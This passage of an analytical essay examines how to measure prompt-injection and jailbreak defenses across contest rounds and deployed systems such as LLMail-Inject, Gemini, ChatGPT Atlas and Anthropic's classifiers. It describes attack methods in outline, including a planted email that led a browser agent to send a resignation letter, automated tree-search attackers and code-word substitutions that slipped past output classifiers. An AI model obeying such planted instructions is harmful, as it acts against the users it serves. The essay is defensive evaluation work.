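The mix of sub-levels also changed. The second phase dropped both scenarios in which a search component chose the emails. On GPT-4o-mini, teams had succeeded least often in scenario 1, which the organizers kept, so the average success rate on that model would probably have fallen even with the old defenses. On Phi-3, teams had succeeded less often in scenario 4 than in scenario 1, so dropping scenario 4 would tend to raise the average. Abdelnabi and colleagues reproduce a scoreboard, evidently from the second phase, that lists 12 sub-levels for scenario 1. None of them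 used Spotlighting alone, whereas a fifth of first-phase sub-levels did and so had no detector that could catch an email.

The attackers also changed, as another 110 teams, with 218 people, joined for the second phase. They were new to the contest, while returning teams had weeks of practice, so the mix of the two groups could raise or lower the success rate. RainaResearch, one of the top second-phase teams, missed the first phase and had only six days to compete. It might have solved more sub-levels with the full five weeks.

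Teams also made fewer attempts in the second phase, which was three weeks shorter. The average sub-level received about 3,800 submissions, down from about 9,300 in the first phase. Many first successes had taken hundreds of attempts, so fewer teams would have succeeded even if the defenses had not changed. But the stronger defenses may have caused the drop in attempts, if teams gave up because nothing worked. Correcting for the number of submissions might therefore remove part of the effect an analyst is trying to measure.

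The blocklist of first-phase attacks is harder to classify. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe it both as a new defense and as a way to prevent duplicate submissions. If a product used the same blocklist, the attacks it stops should count in the defenders' favor. But if the blocklist is only a contest rule against resubmitting old emails, the second phase provides no evidence on whether those emails still work.

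The organizers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of their changes to the defenses. They say the second phase was meant to expose a stronger set of defenses to another round of adaptive attacks and was not a controlled test of each part. They also say that running a separate competition for every component was not feasible. That is a fair reason for not holding seven competitions, although they could have varied some of the defenses within a single one.

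### Old and new detectors on old and new attacks

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from both phases on old and new detectors. This helps separate changes in a detector from changes in the attacks. For the text classifier, Prompt Shields, the replays give four recall figures:

| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks | Difference between attack sets |
|---|---|---|---|
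| Version 1 | 60.4% | 42.5% | −17.9 points |
| Version 2 | 67.8% | 48.7% | −19.1 points |
| Gain from the update | +7.4 points | +6.2 points | |

The update helped on both sets of attacks. But a company that tested each version only on the attacks current at the time would see the result fall from 60.4% to 48.7% and conclude that the update had made the classifier worse. That 11.7-point drop combines a 17.9-point loss from the change in attacks with a 6.2-point gain from the update.

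The update also helped less against the new attacks when measured by the classifier's miss rate, which fell by 19% on first-phase attacks (from 39.6% to 32.2%) and by 11% on second-phase attacks (from 57.5% to 51.3%). A developer who tested the update only on the old attacks would have overestimated how much it helped against the new ones.

TaskTracker's results moved in the opposite direction. The version built on Phi-3 caught 76.1% of first-phase attacks and 89.6% of second-phase attacks. The detection rate rose from 94.9% to 99.1% for the version built on Phi-3.5 and from 88.1% to 99.8% for the one built on Phi-4, so the ranking of these two newer versions reversed between phases.

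Abdelnabi and colleagues take the falling recall of some detectors, particularly the text classifier, as a sign that the attacks became harder. The TaskTracker results show that whether they became harder depends on the detector. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the second phase's prompts told the assistant more firmly to ignore instructions in emails. An attack that still worked may have had to pull the model further from its task, which is what TaskTracker measures.

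The LLM judge caught 99.4% of first-phase attacks and 96.5% of second-phase attacks, so its miss rate rose almost sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%. But the judge had different instructions in each phase, and Abdelnabi and colleagues report a single row of results without stating which instructions they used. They produced the second set by giving a language model the first-phase attacks that had evaded the judge and asking it to improve the instructions. If the 99.4% comes from the second set, the judge was tested partly on attacks used to write its instructions. If each phase's attacks were judged under that phase's instructions, the difference between the two figures combines the effects of the new instructions and the change in attacks.

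#### How the attacks got into the samples

The samples contain 25,323 distinct emails from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. To be included, an email had to trigger the email tool during the contest, even if a detector caught it or the address or content was wrong. This requirement limits the samples to real attacks, since many other submissions were tests or failures that might not have harmed anyone.

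The rule also favors forceful emails, which may be easier to detect. In the first phase, about 19% of detected submissions triggered the tool (34,000 of 183,000), but only 4% of undetected ones did (7,200 of 180,000). Part of this gap comes from the Spotlighting sub-levels, where nothing could be detected and Phi-3 rarely made the tool call. Still, the recall figures cover only emails that work on the model, and recall is probably lower on the milder emails participants also tried.

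Triggering the tool was also harder in the second phase because the model had firmer instructions, software stripped special markers from emails, and emails could not resemble successful first-phase attacks. The same selection rule therefore picked out different kinds of email in each phase.

Most of the emails weren't aimed at the text classifier. It was used, alone or with other defenses, in two fifths of the first-phase sub-levels and apparently a third of the second-phase ones. Attackers who concentrated on it would probably push its recall below all four figures in the table.

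### Attempts, teams and the wait for a first success

Suppose a team sends 500 emails to one sub-level before it finds one that works, then sends the same text to a second sub-level and succeeds immediately. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 0.2% on the first and 100% on the second, although the two may be equally hard. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that the ASR in a contest mixes difficulty with the effort of developing an attack. If returning teams did most of that work in an earlier round, their ASR could rise in the next round even against a somewhat better defense.

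The team success rate (TSR) avoids this problem because each team counts once per sub-level. In the example, it would be 100% on both. But a team that sends one careless email and leaves counts as a failure, just like a team that tries for a month without success. A shorter round or an influx of casual participants therefore lowers the TSR. To check whether such differences affected their ranking of the defenses, Abdelnabi and colleagues recomputed it with only the teams that had solved several sub-levels, and it stayed similar.

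The average number of attempts before a first success leaves out teams that never succeeded, and the successful teams varied widely. Against the text classifier, successful teams made 89 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 426. If all teams had the same constant chance of success per attempt, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. A few teams with very long searches must have raised the average a lot, so the median would better describe a typical successful team.

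The order in which teams worked also matters. Against the same classifier, the average was 157 attempts in scenario 1 and 49 in scenario 2. Scenario 1 may have been harder, or teams may have started there and reused what they learned. Abdelnabi and colleagues averaged over all four scenarios to limit this bias, but they couldn't randomize the order afterward.

A shorter round can make a defense look easier to break if the measure is the average number of attempts that successful teams needed. Suppose every attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. If each team makes up to 1,000 attempts, about 86% of teams succeed, after roughly 340 attempts on average. If each team makes up to 200, about 33% succeed, after about 93 attempts on average. The defense is the same in both rounds, but the shorter round's average includes only successes within the first 200 attempts.

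*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of measures for a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot: the share of attackers who never succeed and the number of attacks per success. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, but a curve showing the share of teams that have succeeded after 10, 100 or 500 attempts would be better still. Medical researchers use similar curves when some patients leave a study early, so that they can include each patient up to the day they left. The LLMail-Inject data include team numbers and timestamps, so others could draw such curves for both phases.

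### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An update that halves p from 1% to 0.5% reduces this chance from 63% to 39% over 100 attempts, but only from 99% to 92% over 500. The same update can therefore look more or less effective depending on how many attempts the rules allow.

Rates this low are common. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. One LLMail-Inject team found an email structure that worked, then had a language model write new emails with the same structure. About one in every 10 to 15 of these got through. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 30 independent variants succeeds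 is about 87% to 96%.

Abdelnabi and colleagues report that Phi-3's responses to the same email varied even with a fixed random seed. An email that failed once might work later, so teams could benefit from resubmitting it unchanged. GPT-4o-mini was more consistent, and resubmitting the same text added little.

#### When some cases are easier than others

The formula can badly overstate risk if the tester applies it to an average. If each of 100 test cases has a 1% chance of breaking per attempt, about 63 will break within 100 attempts. If instead one case breaks every time and the other 99 never do, the average chance is also 1%, but only one case will break.

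Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation between cases with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many cases have a chance close to zero. The share of cases still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was.

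In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which gives an average success rate of 9% on a single attempt. The model predicts that 74% of cases will break within 100 attempts, whereas practically all would break if every case had the same 9% chance per attempt. In jailbreak tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per case to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

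Rankings can also reverse as attempts accumulate. In tests by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they made Llama 2's answers more random. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of working instead of almost none. An updated defense could likewise look unchanged on single attempts but be better or worse against a persistent attacker.

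*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a case as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which has probability p^k for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. An attack that works 90% of the time will work ten times in a row only 35% of the time. This measure suits an attacker who needs a reliable method, but not one who needs to succeed only once, such as someone trying to steal one file.

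### When no attack succeeds

If n independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

No team in the second phase of LLMail-Inject beat GPT-4o-mini with all defenses combined. If the two sub-levels with this setup received an average number of submissions, about 7,600 attempts failed in total. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.04% per attempt. But teams sent many versions of the same email, and near-identical versions tend to fail for the same reason.

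Learning violates the assumption in another way. A team's first 1,000 emails may have almost no chance of succeeding, while the next 50 have a good chance because the team has found an approach that works. The automated attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against Data Sentinel followed this pattern. If a contest ends before the discovery, the team's failures put no upper limit on how well it could do a week later.

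Counting teams instead of attempts gives a more cautious limit. On the second-phase scoreboard, 23 teams had solved the easiest sub-level of scenario 1 and none had solved the hardest. If all 23 made a serious attempt on the hardest one, up to about 12% of similar teams might still be able to solve it. In scenario 4 of the first phase, about 17% of teams had beaten the full stack on GPT-4o-mini. If that were still the true rate, 23 serious teams would all fail only 1.5% of the time, but ten would all fail 16% of the time. The zero is therefore good evidence of a real improvement if about two dozen teams tried hard, but fairly weak evidence if only ten did. Teams also aren't fully independent, because they share public advice, and this comparison uses different scenarios from the two phases.

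#### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should shift belief from a higher rate of harm to a lower one. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time. If 520 independent tests produce no failures, they should become about 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should make them only about 56% confident. A result with no failures is therefore weaker evidence that an update halved the failure rate when failures were already rare.

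Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a defense is good when the attackers are better, provided they would do much worse against a good defense than a bad one. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a risky system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 9. If the campaign would succeed against the safe system 85% of the time, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

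Contest organizers need to know how the second-round attackers would have done against the old defense. The attackers' failure against the new defense is strong evidence that the update helped if they would easily have beaten the old one, but hardly any evidence if they would have failed against that too. Kaur's calculations assume roughly independent trials, and the paper says the most important open question for its results is how adaptive testing behaves when harms are very rare.

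### What attackers are told to look for

Organizers may also rewrite the instructions to participants between rounds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, detail and use of examples. They then tested some of these differences in a simulation where all the attackers were language models, so the results may not carry over to people.

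The attacks came from five sets of instructions used in real exercises. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and an automated procedure refined them against each of five target models. This gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable responses for another model to judge.

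| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / in great detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The area of harm named in the instructions affected attack success almost as much as the choice of target model did. A typical difference between areas changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 between target models. More specific instructions sometimes lowered the success rate. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific harm, probably because the specific request made the model more likely to refuse.

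The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the sample size suggests. Feffer and colleagues compared original instructions that had them with others that didn't, rather than adding or removing them. With only five originals, some other difference could explain the gap. The main patterns did reappear when they used a frontier model as the attacker and as a target.

If examples do have this effect on people, dropping them from the second-round instructions could lower a contest's ASR by a third even if the defense stayed the same. Changing only the description of the defense in the instructions would avoid this problem. Feffer and colleagues also want organizers to publish their instructions with the results so readers can check for such differences.

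### Designs that could separate the explanations

Researchers have already tried several remedies, though mostly one at a time or within a single round.

| Remedy | What it would help separate | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| An unchanged defense in both rounds | The update from changes in attackers, time and rules | Partly: LLMail-Inject kept an older TaskTracker |
| Random assignment of teams | The defense from teams' own choices | Within one round of the Gandalf game |
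| Replay in both directions | Changes in the detector from changes in the attacks | LLMail-Inject |
| Equal budgets | The defense from the attackers' effort | The dialogue-safety experiment and some automated tests |
| A regression set | New protection from the loss of old protection | The dialogue-safety experiment and LLMail-Inject |
| A fixed false-positive rate | Better detection from more flagging | Partly, in the LLMail-Inject replays |

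#### A control defense and random assignment

The most useful addition would be to keep the old defense running in the second round and randomly assign teams to the old or the new one. None of the contests described so far has done this, so this recommendation is an inference from the problems above. Suppose 60% of teams beat the old defense in the first round, and in the second, 40% beat the old defense and 25% beat the new one. The raw drop is 35 percentage points, but 20 of those points would have been lost without the update, so the update accounts for the other 15.

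The old defense would also need a blocklist, because otherwise returning teams could resubmit their old emails to it. The blocklist would then be part of both conditions, so organizers would have to measure its effect separately.

LLMail-Inject came close to having a control. Its second-phase scoreboard lists TaskTracker on Phi-3, apparently the first-phase version, beside two newer versions on Phi-3.5 and Phi-4. When the assistant ran on Phi-3, 19 teams had beaten the old version, 16 had beaten the Phi-3.5 version and 13 had beaten the Phi-4 version. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 5, 4 and 3. All three versions faced the same pool of teams under the same rules, so the detectors probably explain some of the differences. But the differences are small, the scoreboard may not show the final results, and teams chose which sub-levels to attack.

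The Gandalf experiment, in which 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts in autumn 2024, shows that random assignment is practical. Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned each player one of three language models and one of three versions of the task, and randomized the order of three defenses in the middle of the game. Players gain experience as they play, and randomizing the order keeps the same defense from always facing the more experienced attackers.

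Even so, some selection remained, because players had to pass an easier level before they reached the randomized ones. That level was slightly harder with GPT-4o-mini, so the players who passed it on that model may have been more skilled. Pfister and colleagues account for this by comparing only how much protection each defense added to the easier level. A phased contest has the same problem with returning teams, which are probably more committed than those that left. Organizers could assign returning and new teams to defenses separately, so that each defense gets a similar mix.

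The number of teams limits what such an experiment can detect. Organizers need about 150 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer than 300 teams took part in the whole first phase of LLMail-Inject. Testing seven changes separately would take about 2,100 teams, which supports the organizers' view that this wasn't feasible. Detecting a large drop, from 60% to 17%, would take only about 20 teams per group, so the organizers could probably have compared the complete old stack with the complete new one.

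They could also have switched each change on or off at random for each team. Every team would then contribute to the estimate for every change, so about 300 teams could be enough to estimate the effects of all seven changes if the changes didn't affect one another much. Defenses often affect one another, however, because an email that avoids one detector may be easier for another to catch.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a smaller remedy for exercises in which testers choose what to work on first. Organizers could give them fixed queries in a random order, or start them at different points in the same order. The paper doesn't report a trial of either option.

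#### Replay and equal budgets

Replaying one round's attacks against the other round's defense is easy, but what the result shows depends on the direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that in the 2026 competition with 464 participants, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. Replaying first-round attacks on a stronger second-round defense will therefore often make the update look very effective. Replaying second-round attacks on the old defense helps show whether the new attacks are stronger in general or only suited to the new defense.

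Equal budgets require a limit on the number of attempts as well as on their rate. LLMail-Inject didn't equalize how many attempts teams made on each sub-level. Dinan and colleagues' limit of two tries per point makes rounds easier to compare but gives attackers little chance to learn. A limit of several hundred attempts, with results reported at several stages, would be a reasonable compromise. Organizers would also have to give attackers the same feedback in both rounds.

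#### Old attacks and harmless email

The text classifier's gain of 7.4 percentage points on first-phase attacks is a net figure, so there may be some attacks that only version 1 caught. Abdelnabi and colleagues can't release the classifier, but they have published its output for every submission, which should let others look for these attacks.

Comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate requires harmless emails that resemble the mail the detectors would screen in use. For the replays, Abdelnabi and colleagues set the thresholds for the text classifier and TaskTracker so that neither flagged any of their synthetic harmless emails. The judge flagged none either. On the 1,000 real emails from Enron, at the contest's settings, TaskTracker flagged 4.0% when built on Phi-3 and 5.7% when built on Phi-4. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the newer version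 catches more attacks partly because it flags more email of all kinds. A fairer test would set both thresholds so that each version flags the same share of a company's ordinary mail, then compare their recall on attacks that neither was trained on.

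## Deployed systems whose defenses keep changing

Contest organizers can keep an old defense running for comparison. A company that finds a hole in its email assistant will usually want to close it for everyone, even if that makes the effect of the repair harder to measure. Its defenses therefore change in a continuing cycle:

1. Someone finds an attack that works. This may be one of the company's testers, an outside researcher, or an analyst who notices something odd in the logs.
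2. Engineers reproduce the attack on a test copy of the system and write variations to learn how far the weakness extends.
3. They retrain the model, adjust a filter, or change the software around it.
4. They check that the attack and its variations now fail and that the system still does its ordinary work.
5. They release the update, and the search starts again.

LLMail-Inject went through this cycle once, between its two phases. Its organizers had every submission on file, and a program identified the successful ones. A company, by contrast, doesn't know who its attackers are, and someone who has stolen a file has good reason to hide the theft.

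The contest's updated defenses also had to hold for only five weeks, whereas attackers of a live system can return whenever a better method appears, or save a working attack until it is most useful. The organizers lost nothing when their detectors flagged 10% of harmless email, but a company would lose customers.

### Gemini under old and new attacks

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published detailed figures for one round of the cycle in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Automated attackers tried to make Gemini 2.0 Flash leak private data, such as a passport number, after it read a malicious email or calendar entry. Each attack text had to work across many conversations the attacker had not seen. Without a defense, finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

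The developers used these attackers to generate thousands of working injections. They paired each one with a safe response, in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the injection, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They left the calendar tool out of this training so they could test the model on a tool the training had not covered.

They first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then they let three automated attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each attacker's best text succeeded.

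| Attacker | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes, another criticizes | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of these rates fell from 89% to 42%. But a real attacker would choose the tree search, which still succeeded almost every time in the calendar test. It also took fewer queries to find its best text on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (4,320). According to the paper, the developers would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at replay.

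In the calendar test, a simple change to the prompt worked better than retraining. The developers followed the retrieved data with a warning not to reveal private information. This cut the tree search's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, such a warning gets in the way when a user wants the assistant to share private data, such as a passport number for a travel agent.

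To check for harm to normal use, the paper cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on LMArena, a public chatbot leaderboard, where it matched other top models. The score suggests that general quality held up, but it would probably not reveal whether the model had started to ignore legitimate requests in emails. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, so the security training may not explain the whole difference between them.

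Google DeepMind made all of these measurements itself, on models without the extra safeguards of the public product. The closest to an outside check is the search by Nasr and colleagues, which succeeded in all 80 of its AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense. But seven people worked on both that paper and the Gemini one.

### Atlas and its internal attacker

According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI found the attacks that prompted its December 2025 update to Atlas by training a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model can test an injection in a simulator before finalizing it, and the simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

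In one example, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrains the agent on such attacks and uses records of them to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

OpenAI says that its attacker found strategies that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports, but it doesn't give success rates from before or after the update or say how long the repair took. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that several social media users had shared successful injections soon after the browser's launch. Those examples confirm that the problem was real, but they can't show whether the December update helped. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that prompt injection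 will ever be fully solved.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more about how long attackers needed. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that block conversations about subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. The company is mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

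Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a bounty program with ten questions and a public demonstration with eight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a later generation of the system and reports further testing.

| Exercise | Attackers | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype, over two months | 183 | More than 3,000 | 0 |
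| Public demonstration, February 3–10, 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 | 1 |
| Tests of the later generation | Not given | More than 1,700 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank the three systems. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as they did in the demonstration, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%, and the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is 63%. Either zero could easily occur with a system no stronger than the one in the demonstration.

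Other results are stronger evidence for the later generation. Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any method it has tested. During a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the first generation's.

Outsiders carried out the attacks in the bounty and the demonstration, but Anthropic wrote the questions and decided what counted as success. Four participants in the demonstration got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The UK AI Safety Institute and two companies tested other prototypes, but Anthropic didn't include their results in its announcement.

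The demonstration tested an unchanged defense. It held for five days, and all four complete successes came in the last two days. Anthropic points out that on a live system it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers during the week. It also notes that participants had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would instead have to test the instructions in practice.

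Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting the classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, while attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may require weeks or months of work. Attacks using code words show how long a deeper repair can take. Some successful participants in the demonstration had replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. The output classifier read the model's answers without the questions, so it could miss the substitution. The later generation of classifiers reads both together. Anthropic published that redesign in January 2026, 11 months after the demonstration, though it may have introduced partial repairs sooner.

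Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks that nobody has reported to it. It runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, pays vendors to watch forums and black markets, and offers bounties of up to $26,000. In May 2025, it closed one bounty program and moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

### Simulating the cycle

Live systems rarely allow a clean comparison, so researchers have also built simulations. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defender can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. It covered six known strategies, such as hiding a request in a cipher or filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

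Their method used a language model to turn the observed jailbreaks into about 1,000 similar ones for each strategy, then used this larger collection to update several kinds of defense. The best was a retrained filter that reads the user's input. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies and more than 15 when they used altered versions. The refusal rate on harmless queries rose only slightly.

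Retraining with the extra examples left attacks with an average success rate of about 1.3% across both sets, compared with 12% without them. Filters that searched for character patterns worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effectiveness against altered versions than the retrained filter did.

But Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves. In the cipher attack, for example, they replaced a simple letter-shifting code with Morse code. Nobody studied the retrained filter to find a way around it, so the factor of 15 measures how well the update carries over to variants they selected. They leave attackers who know about the method to further research. They also assume that the defender can recognize every successful jailbreak afterward, so their test leaves out jailbreaks that go undetected.

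In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) let attackers respond while the defense was changing. After each task, a language model judge reads the record of the agent's actions. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a general rule for avoiding that failure and adds it to the agent's instructions when it seems relevant to a later request. These updates don't change the agent's weights.

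Two automated jailbreakers queried the defended agent and revised their prompts. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the evolving rules reduced one attacker's success rate from 98% to 17.8% and the other's from 50% to 7.8%. The best of four other defenses left these rates at 79.7% and 35.2%. On the other two models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the best competing defense came within four percentage points of the evolving rules in three of four comparisons.

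The most informative test compared a defense that kept updating its rules with one whose rules were frozen after the first 100 harmful requests. On GLM 5.2, one attacker's cumulative success rate was 23.4% with no defense, 13.4% with the frozen rules, and 9.4% with continued updates. Because the same attack method faced both versions, this comparison comes close to providing the control group that security contests have lacked. Most of the benefit came from the early rules. The further four-point drop from continued updates is less certain because it comes from a single sequence of requests.

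These attackers could revise their wording, but they used published methods that weren't designed to attack the rule-writing process. An attacker who knew about that process could look for harm that the judge misses, since the system would then write no rule, or could try to trigger rules that block ordinary work. Something similar happened by accident when the system kept learning during harmless tasks. The judge misclassified some of them as harmful, and the agent scored 63.1% on such tasks, compared with 66.9% without any rules.

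Le and colleagues also report a 0.42% success rate for prompt injections on AgentDojo, but those attacks did not change in response to the defense. Their adaptive tests covered only jailbreaks.

### Time to repair and time to the next break

Suppose two companies' email assistants each let through 5% of the attacks in a test, but one company fixes a new vulnerability in two days and the other takes two months. The second company's users are exposed for much longer, and the attack success rate doesn't reflect this.

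Engineers who study the reliability of machines have a simple formula for this. Let B be the average time from a repair to the next break, and R the average time from a break to its repair. If only one hole is open at a time, the system is vulnerable for a share of time equal to

R / (B + R).

If a system is broken 30 days after each repair and takes five days to fix, it is broken 5/35 of the time, or 14%. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time to the next break reduces this to 7.7%. A company with no better defense available can therefore still protect its users by making repairs faster.

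R has to include the time before anyone notices the attack. If attackers use a hole for 55 days before the company discovers it, and the company then takes five days to repair it, the system is vulnerable for 60 of every 90 days, or 67% of the time, although the company's records would show a five-day repair.

A quick repair also helps more when the attacker needs more time. Anthropic expects someone who wants help with a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for five days is of limited use. But a prompt injection that steals a file needs only one email. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single harmful output can do serious damage.

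Calendar time is a poor measure of B because a popular system attracts more attackers. Hours of attacker effort are better, provided they include the hours of people who failed. In Anthropic's demonstration, the four participants who answered all eight questions took 50 hours on average, but the total effort was 3,700 hours, or 925 per complete success. The true figure may be higher, because Anthropic describes the 339 participants as people who had already got past the first question, so the total may leave out the hours of those who never did.

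To calculate these measures for a live system, a company would need to record when each attack first worked, when staff learned of it, and when the repair reached users. It could estimate the first date by rerunning the attack on saved older versions. It would also need attackers to test whether each repair closes the hole. The developers' accounts described here don't include such a record. Anthropic says only that it can often make repairs in 1 to 10 days, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no repair times.

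Undetected successes are the hardest to count, but a company can estimate how many it misses by testing its monitoring on known attacks. Anthropic plans to check whether its monitoring identifies bounty program participants who get past the classifiers. If the monitoring caught 60% of them, the company could estimate that it misses about two real successes for every three it finds. It probably misses more, because criminals try harder than bounty hunters to stay hidden.
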